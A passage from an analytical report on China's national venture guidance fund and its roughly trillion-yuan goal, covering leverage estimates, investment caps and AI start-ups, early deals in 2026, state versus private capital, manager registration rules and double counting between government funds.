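| Zheng's version of the trillion | 1,070 | 30 | 1,100 | 11% | 11 |

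The first two estimates may well describe the same plan. A third of 600 sub-funds is 200, and if the Greater Bay Area's 200 sub-funds held 130 billion yuan, they would average 650 million each. The average size can be at most one billion, so 600 sub-funds could hold no more than 600 billion. The lower estimate is probably the better guide, because it comes from one of the funds that has to raise the money and dates from ten months after the launch. But it is a projection, and the other two regions may do better or worse.

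The share of sub-fund capital that the regional funds must supply is a useful test of each scenario. Lin and Tang put the usual ceiling for a parent fund at 20 to 30%. The first estimate requires a share at about the top of that range, and the second requires one at the bottom. Shanghai's recent plans are similar to the second. In January 2026 its three main industry parent funds chose 17 sub-funds, in which they would invest 4.71 billion yuan of a combined 22.89 billion, or 21%, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). So 630 billion yuan is conceivable if every region can raise money as Shanghai hopes to. Reaching a trillion would require a share of 11 or 12%, with other investors putting in seven or eight yuan for each yuan from a regional fund.

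Most of the shortfall arises at the regional level, where outside investors have promised only about 50 billion yuan, a third of the regional funds' total. Earlier guidance funds aimed to raise 70% of their capital from outside the government budget. If the regional funds had done so, they would have 333 billion yuan. If they then put 80% of that into sub-funds, supplying 30% of the sub-funds' capital, and invested the rest directly, the total would be about 956 billion yuan. Officials may have reached "nearly 1 trillion" this way, but this is a guess.

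The caps also make a trillion yuan hard to spend. In amounts of 50 million or less, it would take at least 20,000 investments, or 2,000 a year for ten years. By comparison, 玉渊谭天 counted a little over 500 publicly reported financings in the Chinese robotics industry in the first 11 months of 2025, a boom year. Even 420 billion yuan would take at least 8,400 investments. Both figures would be lower if the caps do not apply to the 30% that sub-funds may invest in older companies.

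### What could close the gap

The simplest way to close the gap is to have more sub-funds. Pan's version of the trillion requires 970 sub-funds at 1 billion yuan each. Outside investors would then have to put in 850 billion yuan, compared with 270 billion under the Greater Bay Area's projection.

The government could also add regional funds. At the Greater Bay Area's rate, each new fund of 50 billion yuan would add about 140 billion to the total, so four more, making seven, would bring it to nearly a trillion. But if the central government paid two-thirds of each new fund, as it seems to have done for the first three, it would need roughly another 130 billion yuan, and the leverage would stay at 4.2.

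The third way is to include money that other investors put into the same start-ups, often in the same round as a sub-fund and in much larger sums later if the company does well. This would make a trillion fairly easy to reach, but it would also credit the fund with investment that might have come anyway, the problem that divided the studies of earlier guidance funds. 刘's account does not support this method, since it places the trillion yuan at the level of the regional funds and sub-funds. But at the launch, Bai spoke of "an investment ecosystem worth trillions of yuan", as Ouyang reported, and that phrase is broad enough to include the other investors' money.

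### What the caps mean for AI

Fifty million yuan is about $7 million, which buys roughly a tenth of the shares in a company valued at just under 500 million yuan. That is a useful sum for a young company developing an AI application, a specialised chip or a robot part, but far too little to train a leading AI model. China's best-known model developers are also worth billions of dollars, so the cap on valuation would exclude them even if many sub-funds pooled their money.

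This fits some regional plans better than others. 玉渊谭天 responds to the concern that the three funds will copy one another by pointing out that local AI plans differ. Guangdong plans to combine AI with robots, and Zhejiang, in the Yangtze River Delta, emphasises smart products and devices. Start-ups can do both with modest sums. Beijing wants high-end chips and leading large models, which the sub-funds can support only marginally.

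Direct investments may be an exception to the caps. 刘 reports that they are meant to fit in with major national projects, which is a different purpose from finding very young companies. On 22 October 2026 the Greater Bay Area fund joined a "C+" financing of Huaxin (Zhuhai) Semiconductor (华芯（珠海）半导体), whose laser chips are used in data centres and displays. 王 lists eight earlier financings since 2020. The company's main subsidiary dates from 2015 and already mass-produces some of its chips, and another subsidiary plans a factory project costing 3.39 billion yuan. 王 gives no valuation, but such a company is unlikely to be worth less than 500 million yuan, so either the valuation cap does not cover direct investments or the fund can make exceptions.

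The cap on the size of each investment may still apply. The Greater Bay Area fund would need 200 direct investments of 50 million yuan to spend its 10 billion, or 20 a year over ten years. It made 15 in the eight months after it registered as a private fund in February, which is close to that pace, but this is only weak evidence without the size of each deal.

Even without caps, direct investment could not pay for much training of large models. The three regional funds can invest about 30 billion yuan directly, or roughly 3 billion a year (about $430 million), and that money has to cover all the other fields as well as AI.

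## The first investments of 2026 and where the money comes from

By the autumn of 2026, all three regional funds were choosing sub-funds and companies. The Yangtze River Delta fund has the fullest public record. By the end of October, it had put 66 sub-funds and 12 direct investments through a first review, with planned investment of 18.5 billion yuan. Of these, 19 sub-funds and seven direct investments, worth 5.6 billion yuan, had final approval. Huo Fupeng, the national company's chairman, gave these figures at a regional innovation event, as 金 reported in *从基础研究重大专项到551亿创投基金，长三角如何接力科创* (2026).

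The final approvals cover about a tenth of the fund, which has grown to 55.1 billion yuan. That is a reasonable pace for a fund with ten years to invest. Payment comes after approval, because a sub-fund must still sign up its other investors and venture funds usually collect money in instalments. 金's report has no figure for money paid in, or for sub-funds that have finished raising their capital.

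Huo's numbers allow a rough check on leverage. If the seven approved direct investments are each at the cap of 50 million yuan, they take 350 million yuan and leave 5.25 billion for the 19 sub-funds, an average of 276 million each. The same calculation for everything that passed the first review gives 271 million. Since sub-funds may average no more than 1 billion yuan, the regional fund seems to be supplying at least 27% of their capital. To reach a trillion yuan as Pan describes, that share would have to be about 12%. At 27%, the three regional funds together would end up with roughly 490 billion yuan, or 4.9 times the central money.

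This estimate could be wrong. The direct investments may exceed the cap, but even at 200 million yuan each, the regional fund's share of the sub-funds would be about 22%. The average size limit may apply across all three regions, which would allow the Yangtze sub-funds to be bigger. The regional fund may also be paying more at the start, while other investors wait to see how it operates.

The other two funds have released less. The Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund had paid its first contribution by March 2026, according to GMT8 Press, which gives no amount. The National Business Daily reported that in July the fund's manager, CICC Capital, signed letters of intent with nine sub-fund managers at an event in Tianjin. Two of the nine are named after TEDA, Tianjin's development zone, and another is Northern Light, an established private venture firm. Tianjin's planning commission co-hosted the event,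 so the city presumably hopes to gain from the fund even without a formal local quota.

The Greater Bay Area fund has the best record of direct investment, with 15 deals between the end of February and late October. About 40% were in semiconductors, and the rest were in fields including AI, robotics and medical devices. 王 names companies including Noitom (诺亦腾), which makes motion-capture equipment, and XGRIDS (其域创新), which makes 3D scanners, but neither develops large AI models. 王 gives no amounts, no count of AI companies and no list of sub-funds.

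### The fifteenth deal

Huaxin (Zhuhai) Semiconductor's C+ round in October fits poorly with a promise to invest early, since the company had already raised money eight times. The choice of investors is also awkward, because all three were state-run and only the regional fund was new. The other two were Shenzhen Capital Group, which manages the regional fund and had owned part of Huaxin since May 2023, and a fund run by another existing shareholder, the venture arm of Zhuhai's high-tech zone.

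A manager has a conflict of interest when it invests other people's money in a company it already holds a stake in, because a new round at a high price raises the value of that stake. But Shenzhen Capital Group knew the company well and put in more of its own money on the same day.

There is a decent case for the investment itself. Huaxin mass-produces laser chips that data centres need to move data between machines. These chips carry 25 or 56 gigabits a second, and the company has begun delivering a 112-gigabit version in small batches. Its planned factory for radio-frequency chips would process 15,000 wafers a month, and few investors in seed companies could help pay for that. Companies at this stage may also need public money more than younger ones do. Caixin's *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem* (2026) describes a "dumbbell" market, in which money goes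 mainly to seed rounds and billion-yuan deals for AI leaders, while many growing companies in between are short of funding. Huaxin is at that middle stage, although investors have hardly neglected the chip industry.

One deal is weak evidence about the fund. 王 gives the stage of five of the 15 rounds: Pre-A, A, Pre-B, B+ and C+. Two of the five are Series A or earlier, the stages the fund's early-investment rule mainly covers. That rule binds the sub-funds, whose choices will matter far more. But officials may be relaxing their language. According to 金, on 3 November Ren Zhongbao of the NDRC included "early-to-mid-stage" companies (早中期企业) among the fund's priorities in future industries, along with the seed and start-up companies originally promised.

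### Whose money it is

The central government borrowed the money for its 100 billion yuan contribution to the fund. 金 reports that the money came from ultra-long special treasury bonds, which China usually issues for 20 to 50 years. The government therefore does not need to sell the fund's stakes early to repay the bonds.

At the launch, Bai Jingyu of the NDRC said the fund hoped to attract local governments, central state-owned firms, financial institutions and private investors, according to gov.cn, the government's website. Only the last group is private by definition. The first insurers to join a regional fund, New China Life, Zhonghui Life and China Re Life, belong to the group around China Investment Corporation, as does the manager of the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund they joined, according to 证券时报 (2026), the Securities Times. The insurers' money comes largely from policyholders rather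 than taxpayers, but it is "outside" money only in a weak sense, because the same state group was on both sides of the deal.

Such arrangements are typical of the market. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to figures from the data firm Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). If they supplied the 2025 share of a trillion yuan, less than 100 billion would be private, or less than one private yuan for each yuan of central money. At the 2021 share, a little over 210 billion would be private. If the total were 490 billion yuan, the 2025 share would leave less than 49 billion private, or under 50 fen for each central yuan.

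The national fund could do better than the market average because it plans to back small, professionally managed funds, which private investors may prefer to large industrial funds run by a province. It could also do worse because its top two tiers are heavily state-funded.

The state supplies a larger share of the capital than it manages. According to Caixin, state-backed firms made up just over a third of equity fund managers in the first half of 2026 and ran 71% of the capital. The figures for capital supplied and capital managed cover different periods and perhaps different funds, but together they suggest that private managers now run a good deal of state money. The national fund's designers want this arrangement, which can improve the choice of companies without bringing in any private capital.

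Kwan attributes the retreat of foreign investors since the late 2010s to tighter data rules, antimonopoly policy and friction between the United States and China. State money may have filled the gap they left, so a rising state share does not prove that the state drove private investors away.

Some foreign-backed money is also coming back through partnerships with local governments. In November 2026 CM Venture Capital, a Shanghai firm whose investors include GE, Samsung and BASF, signed framework agreements with development zones in Hohhot and Liuyang to start funds in yuan, according to Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* (2026). CM's founder, Zhou Min, said such funds could bring in the venture arms of multinational companies as partners. This might be an example of crowding in, but the agreements are preliminary, and both cities lie outside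 the national fund's three regions.

### A richer market with fewer new managers

Money has become much easier to raise since the slump of 2024. Chinese venture and private-equity funds raised 1.05 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, almost 50% more than a year earlier, and invested 565.4 billion, up 32%, according to Caixin. This helps the trillion-yuan plan considerably. In Pan's version, the sub-funds need to raise about 850 billion yuan from outside investors, or 85 billion a year over ten years. That is about 4% of the market's annual fundraising at the pace of early 2026.

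But a large total could again include money that investors would have committed anyway. If the regional funds bought small stakes in venture funds that popular managers would have filled without them, all the money in each fund would still count towards the trillion yuan.

The supply of new managers is a more immediate problem. On 5 June 2026 the State Council's General Office issued guidelines to tighten supervision of private investment funds, an industry with 23 trillion yuan of assets, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds* (2026). These are almost certainly what Caixin calls Document No. 54. Local financial regulators and the securities watchdog must now assess a would-be manager before it can register as a business. They ask who its investors will be and what it plans to buy, but the investors are waiting to see whether it will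 qualify.

Caixin reported that in June, for the first time since registration began 12 years earlier, no private-equity or venture manager succeeded in registering with the industry association. Four registered in July, most of them with ties to state-backed logistics or manufacturing groups. The document cannot be the only cause, because the number of managers was already falling. Over the first half of the year, Caixin counted one new registration for every 18 deregistrations.

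The freeze does not stop the national fund from forming 600 sub-funds, because it can give its money to existing managers. But it makes the fund depend more on established firms and on newcomers that already have state investors. The freeze is likely to hurt independent teams, such as engineers who leave a chip company to start a small fund, even though they may be good at spotting very young companies. Regulators reasonably want to keep out weak and fraudulent managers, but their method seems to favour teams with powerful backers over teams with good judgement.

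Other parts of the change should help. Counties that can no longer start their own funds can instead invest in funds whose managers work for a city or province. Caixin also reports that local governments are phasing out reinvestment requirements and starting to judge funds by whether they strengthen local supply chains or attract skilled people. These tests are looser than a quota, but a mayor can still use them to demand local benefits.

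Nearly 68% of the money went into information technology, chips and biotech in the first half of 2026. Wu Xiaopeng, a manager at the state-owned Guoxin Fund, told Caixin that most of its projects were related to AI and that "emotion is running ahead of evidence". It is hard to see why AI start-ups need a guidance fund's help during a boom. Rising prices also make it harder for the national fund to invest in them. A promising AI company can pass the 500-million-yuan valuation cap after one or two rounds, so the fund would have to find it before other investors do.

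### Counting the same yuan twice

The government has tried to stop its funds from all investing in the same industries. 张驰 of the credit-rating agency Lianhe Ratings complains that the funds' investments look alike. On 12 January 2026 the NDRC and the ministries of finance, science and industry issued trial rules on where such funds may invest. Each province must list its priority fields, and planning officials must give an opinion on the fields a new fund proposes. Similar funds that overlap in one area must adjust and close when their terms end, and officials encourage them to merge.

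The overlap rule applies within an area, so two provinces can both choose AI. Every province's list has to fit the same national plans and industrial catalogue, which makes similar choices quite likely. The January 2026 rules also encourage national-level funds to set up sub-funds jointly with local funds or to invest in local funds directly. This is a sensible way to avoid competition between them, but two or more governments may then claim credit for the same capital.

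Guangdong, whose cities make up most of the Greater Bay Area, has a provincial fund that also has a trillion-yuan goal. If this fund and the Greater Bay Area fund each put 200 million yuan into a sub-fund of 1 billion, each can report that it helped raise 1 billion, and adding the reports together gives 2 billion. Some of the same money may therefore count towards both funds' trillion-yuan goals, so adding the goals together could overstate the total.

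Funds with several government investors are already common. The National Business Daily describes a new 1-billion-yuan fund for advanced materials in Zhuzhou, Hunan. Its investors are a fund for central state-owned firms, Hunan's guidance fund, an investment arm of the state oil company CNPC and a city investment group. Each of the four could count the full billion toward its own leverage, although none of the money is identifiably private. The national fund is not involved, but a sub-fund with similar investors could meet the national fund's rules.

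Some local governments add another layer of funds. In the summer of 2026, Wuhan's Optics Valley, a technology zone, announced four parent funds worth 18 billion yuan. It hopes they will lead to at least 100 billion yuan of new funds by 2030, and to more than 300 billion of total investment. That total is almost 17 times the 18 billion in the parent funds, and it might well include money from a national sub-fund that invested in the same companies.

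The January rules require a new government fund to enter a national register within 20 working days of receiving its first paid-in capital. If officials published the register with each fund's investors and the amounts they had paid, outsiders could remove the duplicates and see how much private money had arrived.

### What ChangXin's success can prove

Supporters of state venture capital can point to ChangXin Memory Technologies, a memory-chip maker that listed its shares in July 2026 after years of backing by the city of Hefei. It is the best evidence that long-term public funding can build a company too slow and costly for ordinary venture investors. Memory chips need very expensive factories, and a newcomer has to survive years of losses while competing with large foreign rivals. Few private funds could have waited that long. The listing also lets early shareholders eventually sell their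 shares and invest the proceeds in other companies.

It is much weaker evidence of the average return on such money. Local governments also backed Neta, an electric-car maker that entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2025, and a fair calculation would include every investment, whether it succeeded or failed. If a sub-fund makes 20 investments of 50 million yuan and loses everything on 19 of them, the last one must return 20 times its price for the fund to break even before fees. Xinhua reports that nearly 90% of companies on Shanghai's technology board had venture or private-equity backing before they listed. That figure has the same weakness, because it leaves out all the companies that never listed.

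Money has been slow to return to an older fund in the Yangtze River Delta. By June 2026 the G60 technology transfer fund, which nine cities support, had approved 1.627 billion yuan for 49 projects and received 12 million yuan from exits, according to 金. Venture funds normally lose money in their early years, so these figures don't yet show whether the fund will succeed or fail.

ChangXin is also a poor model for most of what the national fund plans to do, because Hefei invested heavily in one company and the national fund's caps require it to make thousands of small investments. The fund's direct investments come closest to Hefei's approach, but they will account for only a small part of its money.

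Even a good average return would not account for lost start-up activity in other industries. Research described on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) found that when large amounts of Chinese government venture capital went into favoured industries, it crowded out entrepreneurs elsewhere and reduced start-up activity overall. Hefei's return on ChangXin, for example, does not reflect any companies that were never founded because investors had moved their money into chips.
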